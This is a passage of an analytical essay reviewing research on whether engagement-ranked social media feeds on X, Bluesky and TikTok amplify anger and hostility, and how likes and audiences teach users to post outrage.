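The studies disagree partly because they compare hostile posts with different kinds of posts. In Piccardi and colleagues' data, political posts of every kind drew about 40% more reposts per view than non-political ones. Hostile posts therefore did better than a typical post about cooking or football, but no better than a moderate post about politics. A ranking model that favoured political posts would also promote hostile ones.

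X had also already ranked the participants' feeds. It had mostly shown them posts, hostile or moderate, that its model predicted they would react to, which could shrink a difference in engagement that would be obvious in an unranked feed.

A small number of very active users may account for more of it. Suppose 1,000 people see both the photograph of the tram and the remark about bus drivers. Of these, 980 are ordinary users, who share the tram 0.3% of the time and the remark 0.1% of the time. The other 20 love an argument, and they share the tram 5% of the time and the remark 30% of the time. The remark then gets about seven shares, six of them from the 20, and the tram gets about four. By share count, the remark would look more engaging. In a survey panel that included none of the 20, people would be three times as likely to share the tram.

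These numbers are invented, so they show only that the explanation could work. Marks and colleagues warn that people who engage with posts may differ from the general public, but they leave the question to later research.

A ranking model that predicts each person's behaviour well would show the remark mainly to the 20 and the tram to everyone else. But the model relies on what similar people have done, and some ordinary users will resemble the enthusiasts, so they may see the remark too. Enthusiasts can also spread it by sharing it with followers who would never have shared it themselves.

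The answer also depends on which reaction is measured. A like usually signals approval, and few people approve of being provoked. Rathje and Van Bavel (2025), in *The Psychology of Virality*, use the term "paradox of virality" to describe how widely shared content is often not widely liked. Toxic posts also seem to arouse curiosity, which would keep people on the page even if they didn't like or repost anything. Hiding toxic posts can therefore reduce the time people spend on a platform, even if those posts weren't popular with the people who saw them.

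Replies matter most in the bus drivers example, which assumed that the infuriating post got fewer likes and more replies than the calm one. The evidence from X supports the assumption about likes. The assumption about replies is plausible, given that posts about opponents drew more comments on Facebook. But Piccardi and colleagues didn't compare replies to hostile and moderate posts, and Rathje and colleagues counted comments without knowing how many people had seen each post. Neither study shows whether a viewer is six times as likely to reply to an infuriating post or only slightly more likely, though X has the records to settle this.

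## Does ranking show people more anger than they would choose?

Outsiders can't see how often each viewer replies to an infuriating post, but they can count the angry posts in his feed. Working out why those posts are there is harder. If the man who saw the complaint about the buses follows forty transport campaigners who are always angry, his feed will be angry however the platform ranks it.

Researchers studying YouTube faced this problem. Critics often suggested that its recommendations led viewers down "rabbit holes" to extreme political videos. Milli and colleagues summarise later studies, which found that people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links on other websites, so many of them may have wanted such videos anyway.

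Comparing the ranked feed with a chronological one deals with part of the problem, because the man's choice of whom to follow shapes both. But it doesn't show which posts he would choose. He may follow one campaigner mainly for her rants and find her thoughts on timetables dull, but he can't follow only the rants. A ranking model that picked them out would both amplify anger and please him. To rule that out, someone has to ask him about individual posts.

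### Twenty tweets each

Over 17 days in February 2023, Milli and colleagues compared tweets from Twitter's ranked feed with the newest tweets from accounts that participants followed. Participants installed a Chrome extension that copied the first ten tweets in their ranked feed while covering them so that they couldn't be read. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts each participant followed. Participants then answered questions about both sets, shuffled together, in a survey that took about half an hour.

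For each tweet, participants rated the author's anger, anxiety, sadness and happiness, and their own, from "not at all" to "extremely". They also said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it. If the tweet was political, they answered questions about its leaning, its hostility and how it made them feel about each side. The 806 participants could repeat the exercise in later rounds, and the final data covered 1,730 pairs of feeds.

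The table gives the difference between the ranked feed and the chronological one, in standard deviations (SD). Positive numbers mean more of the emotion in the ranked feed.

| Emotion | Expressed by the author | Felt by the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Anger, political tweets only | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Anxiety | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Sadness | 0.22 | 0.09 |

Milli and colleagues averaged the ratings within each user's chronological feed, then calculated the SD of those averages. If the averages are roughly bell-shaped, a typical user's ranked feed was angrier than about 68% of chronological feeds. The effect would look smaller in SDs of single tweets, because single tweets vary more than averages over ten tweets.

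In the ranked feed, 62% of political tweets expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. That is one more angry tweet in every ten political ones, or a relative increase of about a fifth. The two feeds shared an average of 2.35 of their ten tweets, so the whole difference came from the other seven or eight.

The ranked feed raised expressed anger about twice as much as expressed sadness, and readers' own anger three times as much as their own sadness. Readers also felt somewhat happier (0.12 SD). The researchers had predicted that the ranked feed would leave people happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because platforms test their rankings for whether users come back, but only the prediction about happiness was correct.

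The ranked feed was also more partisan (0.24 SD) and contained more animosity towards the tweet author's political opponents (0.24 SD). Its tweets left readers feeling worse about the other side (−0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own (0.08 SD). The political tweets themselves were more hostile, with 46% in the ranked feed expressing such animosity, against 38% in the chronological feed. A larger number of political tweets could also explain part of the overall differences, because the researchers scored every non-political tweet as zero on these questions.

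The researchers tested 26 outcomes, so a few might have come out significant by chance. But they had registered their hypotheses in advance, and every significant result remained so after a correction for the number of tests.

### What the same people said they wanted

When asked whether they wanted more tweets like the ones they saw, participants rated the ranked feed's tweets slightly higher overall than the chronological feed's (0.06 SD), but they rated the ranked feed's political tweets lower (−0.18 SD). The ranked feed presumably did better with other tweets, such as those about sport or friends' news.

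Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform. For politics, then, revealed and stated preferences conflicted, as they did for Kleinberg and colleagues' party guest with the potato chips. Both differences (0.06 and −0.18) are small, so they don't suggest that users either loved or hated ranking.

The researchers then simulated a feed based on what participants had said they wanted. They took the twenty or so tweets each person had rated, gave a tweet 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten with the highest scores, breaking ties at random. The tweets in this feed expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than those in Twitter's ranked feed, and readers' own emotions differed in the same way. The tweets were also less partisan and less hostile.

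On this evidence, ranking does show people more anger than they would choose. But the simulated feed became less hostile almost entirely by dropping tweets from the other side, including attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents stayed about as common as in Twitter's feed. For example, a Democrat's twenty tweets might include a Republican calling Democrats traitors and a Democrat calling Republicans fools. If she says no to the first and yes to the second, her new feed drops the attack on Democrats and keeps the attack on Republicans. Compared with Twitter's feed, the simulated feed made no significant difference to how readers felt about either side.

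Twitter's ranking showed people a larger share of political tweets from the other side than the chronological feed did (16%, against 11%). A user who complains that the feed keeps showing her infuriating people may object to the anger, the politics, or both, and her answer to a yes-or-no question about the tweet wouldn't show which.

An earlier study of Facebook by Amanda Agan and colleagues found the reverse for race and religion. Ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own group than ranking by stated preference did. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side more deliberately than their own race or religion, in which case asking them to reflect won't remove the preference.

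The simulation had only about twenty tweets to choose from, and Twitter's engagement ranking had chosen half of them. Participants might have welcomed polite tweets from their opponents if any had been available. The simulation also used people's actual answers, whereas a real platform would have to predict them from the few surveys users complete. Each participant rated both her own anger and her wish for similar tweets, one after the other, so some of the drop in felt anger comes from people rejecting whatever had just annoyed them.

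Because people could give only three possible answers, many tweets tied. The researchers tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards the other side, rather than at random. This greatly reduced the amplification of hostile tweets without showing people more of their own side. People apparently didn't care much which of the tied tweets they saw, so the feed could favour the civil ones.

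### Tweets from followed accounts only

Some of the extra anger in this audit may have come from tweets from accounts that participants didn't follow, which only the ranked feed could include, rather than from Twitter's scoring. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) found that about 37% of the tweets in its own participants' ranked feeds came from such accounts.

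Their audit, conducted in France in early 2023, avoids this difficulty by measuring amplification only among followed accounts. A browser extension recorded the tweets that appeared on 463 volunteers' screens. For each kind of tweet, the researchers compared its share of what people saw with its share of what the followed accounts had published. They added up what people saw over two weeks instead of comparing single visits, so the result doesn't depend on what was newest when someone opened the site.

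Twitter amplified emotionally charged tweets and toxic ones (those with insults, threats or obscenities), and it showed fewer neutral tweets. This supports the other audit with a different method and in another country's politics. But it is less specific about anger, because "emotionally charged" includes cheerful tweets and someone can use an obscenity without being outraged.

These figures exclude strangers' tweets, so the scoring must account for some of the amplification of emotional tweets. The scoring also amplified tweets by 162% for accounts that had averaged fewer than 1.4 tweets a week, and reduced them by about 22% for accounts that tweeted more than ten times a day. In this respect, the ranked feed did what its defenders say it does, which is to keep news from friends who rarely post from being buried under tweets from people who post constantly.

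Bouchaud and colleagues' findings may also help explain why ranking showed Americans more of the other side. For left-wing participants in France, Twitter amplified the accounts they followed that shared their politics. But it also added tweets from accounts they didn't follow, and far-right tweets were about four times as common among these as among tweets from accounts they did follow. If something similar happened in the United States, most of the opponents' tweets came from accounts users didn't follow, and users could see fewer of them by switching to the chronological feed, without unfollowing anyone.

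### Nineteen values and a feed that clashes with them

*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) approaches the question through people's values. Nikita Bier was responding to this study in August 2026 when he blamed X's reply predictor for rage bait. The researchers recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. They asked the users what mattered to them, using a standard list of 19 values that includes tradition, caring for others, security and protecting nature. A browser extension collected each user's ranked feed and the posts from the accounts they followed, and a language model labelled the values each post expressed.

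Like the French team, the researchers considered only posts from followed accounts. They estimated how much expressing each value raised or lowered a post's chance of reaching the ranked feed. Obeying rules, keeping society safe and upholding tradition raised it the most, while caring for people, being dependable and protecting nature lowered it.

They then compared these results with each user's own priorities using a rank correlation, which would be 1 if the feed favoured the 19 values in exactly the user's order of importance, −1 if it favoured them in reverse order, and 0 if the two orders were unrelated. Posts from followed accounts matched users' values moderately well (0.302), but the ones the algorithm amplified ran slightly against those values (−0.150).

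The table shows the results by party. The last three rows come from what participants did in the 24 hours after the researchers collected their feeds.

| Compared with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values X amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values X amplified, in a second study | −0.199 | 0.037 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
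| Posts the user replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People liked and reposted what they agreed with. But Democrats, at least, were slightly more likely to reply to posts that clashed with their values. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but X's 2023 ranking formula gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

Epstein and colleagues propose a feedback loop based on this. A Democrat sees a post that offends her values and replies to say so. The model learns that she replies to such posts and shows her more of them. When she replies to those too, it shows her still more. Republicans would be less prone to this loop because they find more posts on X that suit them and so would have less to argue with.

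The loop is plausible and fits what Bier later admitted, but the study is observational. Nobody changed what the model learned from replies to see whether the feed improved. The evidence on replies is also thin. The researchers recorded 961 interactions from 149 people, and only 6.8% of these, about 65, were replies, divided between supporters of both parties. The researchers say the mechanism still needs a causal test with far more data.

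Some of the mismatch might have a simpler explanation. The researchers seem to have estimated one list of amplified values across all users and compared every participant with it. If so, the negative correlation could appear even if X had learned nothing about individual Democrats. A feed that promoted posts about tradition and security to everyone, and demoted posts about caring and nature, would conflict with the values of anyone who valued caring and nature more. Popular posts across X also matched Republicans' values better than Democrats', so a model could learn that preference from users as a whole.

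The reason the parties differ therefore remains unknown. Epstein told 404 Media that there might be more right-wing content on X, or that Democrats might be more likely to engage with posts they disagree with, but that he didn't want to speculate too much. Fast Company Middle East's *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, which presents the research in the team's own voice, gives a much firmer explanation. It calls the weight on replies "the smoking gun" and attributes the party gap to Democrats objecting more to the posts they reply to. It also says the amplified content is over four times as misaligned for Democrats as for Republicans. That ratio means little because the Republican figure is so close to zero that it changed sign in the second study.

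Stanford HAI also wrongly reports in its summary that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The paper counted only likes, reposts and replies as interactions, and it found the opposite for likes and reposts.

Anger is also not one of the 19 values. A post can clash with a reader's values without making her angry, as a bishop's gentle post about tradition might, and a furious post about a polluted river can match her values. The study is therefore better evidence that the feed departs from what people care about than that it makes them angry. Most participants don't seem to notice the departure. When asked which values they thought X amplified, they gave answers that on average agreed slightly with their own values (0.031 for Democrats and 0.162 for Republicans).

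Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) let people set how much each value should count in their feeds, in experiments with 141 and 250 participants. The resulting feeds reflected participants' values and differed substantially from the existing engagement-based ones. Epstein acknowledged to 404 Media that such feeds could become echo chambers, which he called "a very scary and dark reality". Opponents were missing from the feed that Milli and colleagues simulated, which suggests his concern is justified.

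### One website, seen from a desktop

All three audits studied Twitter or X through browser extensions, so they missed people who use only the phone app and anyone unwilling to let researchers record their feed. In the February 2023 audit, 77% of participants leaned left and 53% were under 35, compared with 33% of Twitter users in a large American election survey. Most of the French volunteers had heard about the project through newspapers, radio or advertisements on Twitter, and the group included too few people on the far right to analyse. The 2024 sample was more balanced by design.

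The audits are also short. Milli and colleagues had participants rate ten tweets from each feed, while the French participants saw about 30 in a typical session. Rating twenty tweets in a row is tiring and very different from scrolling, where people skip most posts and may remember only one.

The feed has kept changing. Milli and colleagues cite a report by the newsletter Platformer on 14 February 2023, three days after their study began, that Elon Musk had created a special system for showing users all his tweets first. Since then, X has replaced its ranking model and lowered the weight on replies. None of the published audits discussed here covers the feed after the changes of summer 2026, so Bier's claim of a tenfold cut in rage bait remains untested by these methods.

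Another difficulty is that years of ranking have already shaped the chronological baseline. People tend to follow accounts that appear in their feeds. If ranking introduced the man to his forty furious campaigners, a comparison of the two feeds counts their anger as his own choice rather than an effect of ranking. The people he follows may also have learned to write angrier posts because the ranked feed rewarded them, and the chronological feed shows those posts too. In either case, the gap of 0.47 SD would understate how much anger ranking has added over the years.

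## How do audiences and rewards teach people to post outrage?

The forty transport campaigners in the man's feed may have become angrier because angry posts got them more likes. Suppose the woman who complained about her bus company usually gets five likes. Her complaint is angrier than usual, so the ranking system predicts more replies and shows it to strangers, and by evening it has ten likes. The next time a bus is late, she writes in the same tone. People who see her post and others like it conclude that this is how people talk about buses here, and some of them join in. The ranking system then has more angry posts to choose from.

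This loop involves two kinds of learning. In reinforcement learning, people repeat what earned them a reward, as the woman does when she notices her likes. In norm learning, they work out what is usual or acceptable by watching others, as her readers do. Both also happen offline, but on a platform the company's formula determines how many people see a post, and so how many can reward it.

### Ten likes instead of five

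*How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) draws on the tweet histories of 7,331 people, 12.7 million tweets in all. About half had tweeted about the 2018 Senate hearings on Brett Kavanaugh, and they tended to be politically engaged. The rest were less politically engaged and had tweeted about a 2017 video of a passenger being forcibly removed from an overbooked United Airlines plane.

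The researchers trained a classifier on 26,000 labelled tweets to recognise outrage, counting disgust and contempt as well as anger. They then tested whether likes and shares for outrage on one day predicted more outrage on the next. They adjusted for how often people tweeted, how much outrage they had expressed in the past week and how many likes and shares their other tweets had received. Without that last adjustment, the result might only show that popular people tweet more of everything.

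When feedback for outrage doubled, the model predicted 2% to 3% more outrage the next day. If the woman normally wrote ten furious tweets a day, getting ten likes instead of five would be associated with about a quarter of an extra furious tweet the next day.

Brady and colleagues call this effect small but argue that it can add up over time and across a network. Outrage wouldn't keep growing by 3% a day on its own, because each further rise would need another doubling of feedback. The effect was also weaker in people who had been tweeting for longer. If every doubling had the same effect, a viral jump from 5 likes to about 5,000 would predict 22% to 34% more outrage the next day. This extrapolation suggests that people might learn more from a few big successes than from months of ordinary likes.

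Surprise seemed to matter too. In both groups, people expressed more outrage after their outraged tweets did better than the previous week's average. Doing worse than average predicted less outrage only in the politically engaged group. The researchers suggest this is because platforms display likes prominently, while a lack of likes is easy to overlook. If so, people would learn to post outrage more readily than they unlearn it.

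Angry replies may not discourage people much either. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) includes an exploratory comparison of users whose posts had received crowd-written corrections. It found no significant difference in how posting changed between users who then faced more outrage in fact-checking replies and those who did not. The study measured replies for only six hours, and users might care more about a friend's disapproval than a stranger's.

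Feedback predicted outrage better than it predicted negative tweets in general, which include expressions of sadness and fear. The effect on general negativity was smaller than the effect on outrage among politically engaged users, and absent among other users. Likes may therefore not teach people to post despair in the same way.

The researchers also found signs of norm learning. People whose networks were more ideologically extreme expressed more outrage, even after adjusting for their own ideology, but feedback predicted their outrage less well. They may already have known from the people around them that outrage was welcome, and so relied less on likes. But the team could not measure outrage in the tweets of more than 27 million friends and followers, so it estimated their political extremity instead. People also choose whom to follow, so angry users might seek out extremists rather than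 learn outrage from them.

News could also explain swings in outrage. Rasmussen and Petersen (2023), in *The event-driven nature of online political hostility*, attribute all the major shifts in hostility on American political Twitter during 2020 to offline events. The most hostile and like-minded networks magnified these events, but the events also drew in people with no particular disposition to hostility. Brady and colleagues' result held after they adjusted for each day's events, so the two findings are compatible. News can explain why people in general are angry on a given day, and past likes help explain which of them are angrier than usual.

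The evidence is weaker over longer periods. *Motivation, Attention, and Visual Platform Design* (2026) cites work by Puryear and colleagues finding that moral language rose faster on Twitter and Reddit than in traditional media between 2012 and 2023. Users slowly learning from feedback would produce that trend, but so would a change in who uses the platforms.

### Thirty choices in a laboratory

To test causation, Brady and colleagues ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants scrolled through twelve tweets from an invented social network. In one version of the feed, three-quarters of the tweets expressed outrage, and in the other none did. Participants then chose thirty times whether to "post" an outraged political tweet or a neutral one, with an incentive to collect as many likes as they could.

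In one experiment, people saw either an angry or a calm feed and then chose between outraged and neutral tweets. Outrage earned more likes on average in both groups. On the first choice, before any likes had arrived, people who had seen the angry feed favoured the outraged tweet by odds of about five to one, while those who had seen the calm feed favoured the neutral tweet by odds of less than two to one. Both groups chose outrage more often as the likes came in. The angry-feed group changed less, a pattern also seen on Twitter, but it already favoured outrage and so had less to learn.

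In the other experiment, the rewards matched the feed, so people who had seen a calm feed earned more likes for neutral tweets and learned to choose those instead. This kind of learning is therefore not specific to anger. If audiences rewarded calm posts, or a platform showed calm posts to more people who would reward them, the same process should lead people to post more calmly.

These experiments show that feedback can change what people choose to post. They don't measure how much it does so in ordinary life, because participants were told to seek likes and chose from tweets that someone else had written. People using Twitter normally may care more about being right than about getting likes, or may be tweeting about everyday things such as a holiday.

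### Angrier on the screen than at the keyboard

What readers learn about their community from an angry post depends on how they interpret it. For *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2023), researchers messaged Twitter users within 15 minutes of their posting a political tweet and asked how outraged they had felt when they wrote it. Other people then read the tweets without the writers' names and guessed how outraged the writers had been.

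The main comparisons used 133 authors with 110 readers and 200 authors with 190 readers. A further 350 readers then judged the second group of authors. Each time, readers overestimated the authors' outrage by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. They did not overestimate happiness. People who used social media more to learn about politics tended to overestimate outrage more, but the correlation was weak, at about 0.2.

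It isn't clear why readers see more outrage in posts than the posters report feeling. Readers may expect outrage and see it where there is little. Or posters may write more furiously than they feel, as one would expect if likes had taught them to. Brady and colleagues could not fully separate these explanations, though readers' habits predicted the gap and posters' history of likes did not. The study also included only posters who answered a message from a stranger at a university, so they may not be typical.

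The team next built two feeds from these tweets. The people who wrote the tweets had reported equal outrage across both feeds, but readers had greatly overestimated it in one and judged it fairly accurately in the other. In an experiment with 600 people, those who saw the feed with overestimated outrage rated the network's collective outrage at 5.82 out of 7, compared with 3.53 for those who saw the other feed.

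A further experiment with 1,200 people used the feeling thermometer, but asked participants how warm they thought the network felt towards each party.

| Participants' guess about the network | Feed of overestimated tweets | Feed of more accurately judged tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards its own side | 75 | 56 |
| Warmth towards the other side | 16 | 48 |
| Gap | 59 | 8 |

Participants who saw the overestimated tweets also thought that outraged posts would be more socially appropriate in that network.

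The effects are large partly because of how the researchers chose the tweets. Two tweets whose writers felt equally angry can differ greatly in how angry they sound. The overestimated ones must have sounded much angrier, so people who read them naturally thought the network was angrier. The more informative result is that these people rated the network's anger at 5.82, while other readers who rated the same tweets one at a time gave an average of 5.30. The most furious tweets apparently counted for more in the overall impression.

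In *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, Carriere (2026) found that a processing error had duplicated some observations in the three comparisons of authors and readers. He corrected the error and reproduced all the reported effects, so the error did not cause them. Only testing new participants could show whether the effects hold elsewhere.

### Three feeds on Bluesky

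Reading a made-up feed once is very different from using a feed for weeks. Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter, lets outsiders build their own feeds, so Brady and a larger team could test the loop on real users without a company's permission. They published the results in *Nature* in May 2026.

*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* describes an experiment with 2,000 American Bluesky users who identified as Democrats or Republicans. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. According to the paper's supplement, participants had to keep the assigned feed as their default, log in twice a day, react or post at least three times a week and complete a survey every Sunday.

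One feed was chronological. Another ranked posts by predicted engagement, based on what the participant had reacted to before and what was popular in the wider community. The third, which the researchers call "diversified extremity", started from the engagement ranking and reordered its political posts. It raised constructive posts and lowered toxic ones, along with posts by "superposters", people who post more than five times in 24 hours. Its purpose was to stop a few extreme accounts from dominating.

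Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports that researchers collected about 20 million posts for comparison. It says nearly a quarter of posts on Bluesky contained political language, 6% were toxic, and almost 16% were moral, emotional or about the author's own group.

The engagement feed showed users more of these moral, emotional and group-based posts, and more toxic ones, than the chronological feed did. The differences were larger after the election, when engagement-feed users saw 57.3% more political posts. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that the largest increases, for outrage and political posts, were roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. It doesn't give separate figures for the two categories, but the 80% presumably refers to outrage, since the increase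 for political posts was 57.3%.

Percentages like these can make rare posts sound common. In a simulation before the experiment, 2.9% of all posts were toxic, compared with 4.3% in the engagement feed. That is a 48% increase, or between one and two extra toxic posts per hundred.

The feed that gave less weight to extreme accounts showed fewer toxic, moralised, negative and political posts than the engagement feed. Part of this reduction was built in, because the algorithm ranked political posts lower if a classifier judged them toxic. Kellogg Insight, however, says that nobody had told the algorithm to moderate content. One of *Nature*'s referees had objected to the built-in reduction at the planning stage, saying the test came close to checking whether the researchers' own algorithm worked.

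Participants with the engagement feed overestimated how much people in their network disliked the other political side, which fits the earlier experiments. But they also underestimated how acceptable those people found toxic language, even though the feed showed them more of it.

Northwestern's account quotes Brady as saying that users "underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts", which is the opposite of Kellogg Insight's version. But according to the same Northwestern article, the result went in a direction the team hadn't expected, and only Kellogg's version would have surprised them. Kellogg's version also fits Brady's explanation in Kellogg Insight that toxic posts often start fights, and someone who sees the fights may infer that the community objects.

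This complicates the last step of the loop. In the 2023 experiment, people who saw angrier-sounding tweets thought outrage was more appropriate, but unlike a real feed, theirs didn't show other people objecting. A reader of a real feed may therefore learn that everyone is hostile without learning that everyone approves of it. It's hard to guess whether she would then imitate them, argue with them or keep quiet.

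### Did anyone post differently?

The engagement feed didn't detectably change what people liked, shared or posted. Hardly anyone in the study engaged with the kinds of content in question, and a small minority accounted for most of the engagement, much like the argumentative 20 in the example of the tram and the bus drivers.

The null result is weak, however. In reply to the referees, Brady calculated that for most kinds of content the data could rule out only very large changes (falls of roughly 50–70% or rises of 100–175%). Participants could have become 50% more likely to engage with moralised posts without the study detecting it, so it could not have detected an effect as small as the 2% to 3% found on Twitter in 2021.

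The experiment also changed only what participants read, not who saw their own posts, so it gave them no extra likes for outrage. It therefore tests whether people copy what they see, but provides almost no evidence on whether they repeat what gets rewarded. To test that, a platform could randomly give some people's angry posts a larger audience and follow what those people write for a year, but nobody has yet done this.

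After the election, users of the feed that gave extreme accounts less prominence enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did, but both groups logged in about equally often. The less pleasant feed evidently did not keep people away, at least during a study that required them to log in.

The peer review file gives two other reasons for caution. More people dropped out of the chronological group than out of the others, though the difference was not statistically significant and the conclusions held when the researchers relaxed their rules for excluding inactive people. A referee also objected to the many uncorrected statistical tests. The researchers then corrected the tests for exploratory results but not those for their main predictions, which they said they judged by the pattern across outcomes.

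Another referee asked why the paper split its main results into before and after the election. Brady replied that the approved plan had listed this as a possible check and that the split fitted the data better. That is a fair answer, but the post-election period lasted only two to three weeks, so the most striking figures, including the 57.3%, come from a short and unusual time.

People who used the calmer feed were also no better than those with the engagement feed at estimating how common moral, emotional and group-based posts were. Bluesky's users lean left, so the results may not hold where the two parties meet in larger numbers.

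### Writing for the formula

So far this section has described how ordinary users learn to post outrage. Publishers, politicians and full-time creators watch their engagement numbers far more closely and have more to lose.

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained to a senior Facebook official that the "meaningful social interactions" formula was rewarding his company's worst work. One BuzzFeed post, "21 Things That Almost All White People Are Guilty of Saying", had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, while articles about self-care and animals were struggling. Many of the comments attacked BuzzFeed for publishing the post or argued about race. According to Hagey and Horwitz's 2021 report in the *Wall Street Journal*, Peretti said his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

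Peretti was describing a success and admitting that he disliked what had caused it. That makes his account easier to believe, although BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for readers, which gave him a commercial reason to blame the formula for pieces that failed. Facebook's researchers heard something similar from political parties. The *Journal* reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had moved its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. The estimated shift is much larger than any in the Twitter data, as one might expect from professionals who study the formula.

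Payments strengthen the incentive to post outrage. When Twitter began sharing advertising revenue with some users in July 2023, it paid them for ads shown among the replies to their posts. A post that started an argument could therefore earn more than one that people enjoyed without replying. In late 2024 the company, by then called X, began basing payments on engagement from paying subscribers instead. Pay no longer depended directly on ads among replies, but users were still rewarded for getting reactions.

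People who post rage bait need not be outraged themselves. Winta Zesu, who makes videos in which she plays a vain New York model, told the BBC in 2024 that her most-watched videos owed their success to hateful comments. She had earned $150,000 the year before. The anger comes from her audience, so a classifier that detects outrage would probably find none in her videos. By 2025 the practice was familiar enough for Oxford University Press to make "rage bait" its word of the year, as noted in *From Detection to Characterization* (2026), a study of rage bait on Japanese X.

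Ranking can change what people post even if nobody learns anything. Suppose ten people write about buses, one of them furiously, and none changes style. If the feed shows the furious one to more strangers, she gains followers, while two of the calm ones get bored with having no readers and stop. The average post about buses is now angrier, and newcomers looking for a model will find her first. A study that follows individuals from one day to the next, like the 2021 one, would miss this effect. The effect would also be hard to separate from a change in public taste, since the furious writer may just be a better writer.

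### A model in which the extremes get shared

Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2026) formally model how popularity-based ranking reinforces itself. Their model is about opinions and accuracy, but its reasoning also applies to anger.

In the model, a fixed set of news items addresses a question with a true answer, and some items are closer to that answer than others. Readers arrive one at a time, each with an opinion. A reader is more likely to click on an item if it ranks highly and if it is close to her opinion. After reading it, she may like or share it, and the key assumption is that readers with extreme opinions are more likely to do so. The platform then updates the ranking, counting both clicks and shares, before the next reader arrives.

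Giving shares more weight than clicks can move an extreme article above an accurate one, as an invented example shows. Of a hundred readers, 60 click on the accurate article and 3 of them share it. The other 40 click on the extreme one and 8 of them share it. If a share counts the same as a click, the accurate article leads by 63 points to 48. If a share counts as much as thirty clicks, the extreme article leads by 280 to 150. The next hundred readers then see the extreme article at the top, so more of them click on it and its lead grows.

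In the model, giving shares more weight increases engagement but moves what people read away from the truth. Showing each reader more of what similar people have shared can then pull the two sides further apart. Nobody in the model wants this outcome. It happens because the ranking treats a share as a sign of quality, although the people who share most differ from the people who read.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that extreme readers share more readily than moderate ones. If both shared equally readily, a share would carry much the same information as a click, and giving it extra weight would do little harm. The Bluesky finding that a small minority accounted for most engagement with toxic political posts gives the assumption some support. The model also leaves out writers. Its stock of articles never changes, so it can explain why BuzzFeed's list about white people spread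 further than its articles about animals, but not why BuzzFeed's staff felt they had to write more such lists.

### What outrage is good for

Outrage can still be useful. It motivates people to punish wrongdoing, encourages cooperation and helps start collective action, as Brady and colleagues acknowledge in their 2021 paper. After the video of the United Airlines passenger spread, the airline apologised, settled with the passenger and changed its rules on overbooked flights. A polite letter is very unlikely to have achieved as much, though the video might have spread just as far on an unranked feed.

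Mihailov, Voinea and Vică (2023) argue in *Is online moral outrage outrageous?* that online outrage divides people but also contributes to moral reform that includes those whom the old norms left out. *WTF?! Covid-19, indignation, and the internet*, a philosophical paper on the pandemic, argues that expressing indignation shows others what one is morally committed to, which helps people find and keep friends who share their values. On this view, a woman who posts angrily about the buses may want to find other stranded passengers as much as she wants likes.

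Outrage spreads equally fast whether or not its target deserves it. In January 2019 a video appeared to show white high school students in "Make America Great Again" hats harassing a Native American man in Washington. Longer footage made the encounter look more complicated, and several news outlets issued retractions. By then a great many people had already condemned the boys, and a ranking system that predicts replies could not distinguish this case from the airline's.

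Reducing outrage also has drawbacks. If feedback shapes what people post, platforms can weaken protest movements as easily as strengthen them, and Brady and colleagues warn that designers could influence whether such movements succeed. In a small example from the Bluesky experiment, the feed meant to favour constructive political posts showed fewer of them than the engagement feed did, which surprised the researchers. When Brady investigated this for the referees, he found that about a tenth of the posts classified as constructive also expressed outrage, because they both condemned a wrong and proposed a remedy. Another cause was that the feed ranked superposters lower, and they wrote more constructive posts than other people as well as more toxic ones.

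## Do feeds amplify despair as they amplify outrage?

Outrage gets into feeds largely through replies and shares. Despair seems to attract fewer of both, and Twitter's ranked feed amplified sadness less than anger. But video feeds also count how long people watch, and someone in distress may watch a sad video to the end more than once without replying or sharing.

Three claims about feeds and despair are easily confused. Feeds may show more despair to people who linger on it, seeing it may leave those people worse off, and online communities may reward people for expressing ever deeper distress. The evidence for these claims differs in kind and strength.

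### Learning from a silent viewer

Suppose a student who has just failed an exam opens a video app at midnight and sees forty videos, two of them sad. He watches each sad video twice, spending a minute on each, and gives the other 38 about seven seconds apiece. He doesn't like, share or write anything. The sad videos make up 5% of what he saw but 31% of his viewing time. A crude recommender that filled each day's feed in proportion to the previous day's viewing time would show him 12 sad videos out of 40 the next day, then 31, then 39, if he kept behaving the same way.

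TikTok's real system is more complicated, but it relies heavily on viewing time. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of automated accounts that differed in one respect, such as how long they watched certain videos. Watching changed later recommendations more than liking or following did, and longer or repeated viewing had a bigger effect. An audit more than three years earlier had found that following an account mattered most. The apparent change may be partly due to TikTok ignoring some likes and follows from automated accounts, as it seems to do. Mosnar and colleagues' results also varied when they slightly changed the measure or the topic, and they warn that findings about TikTok often hold only for a short time.

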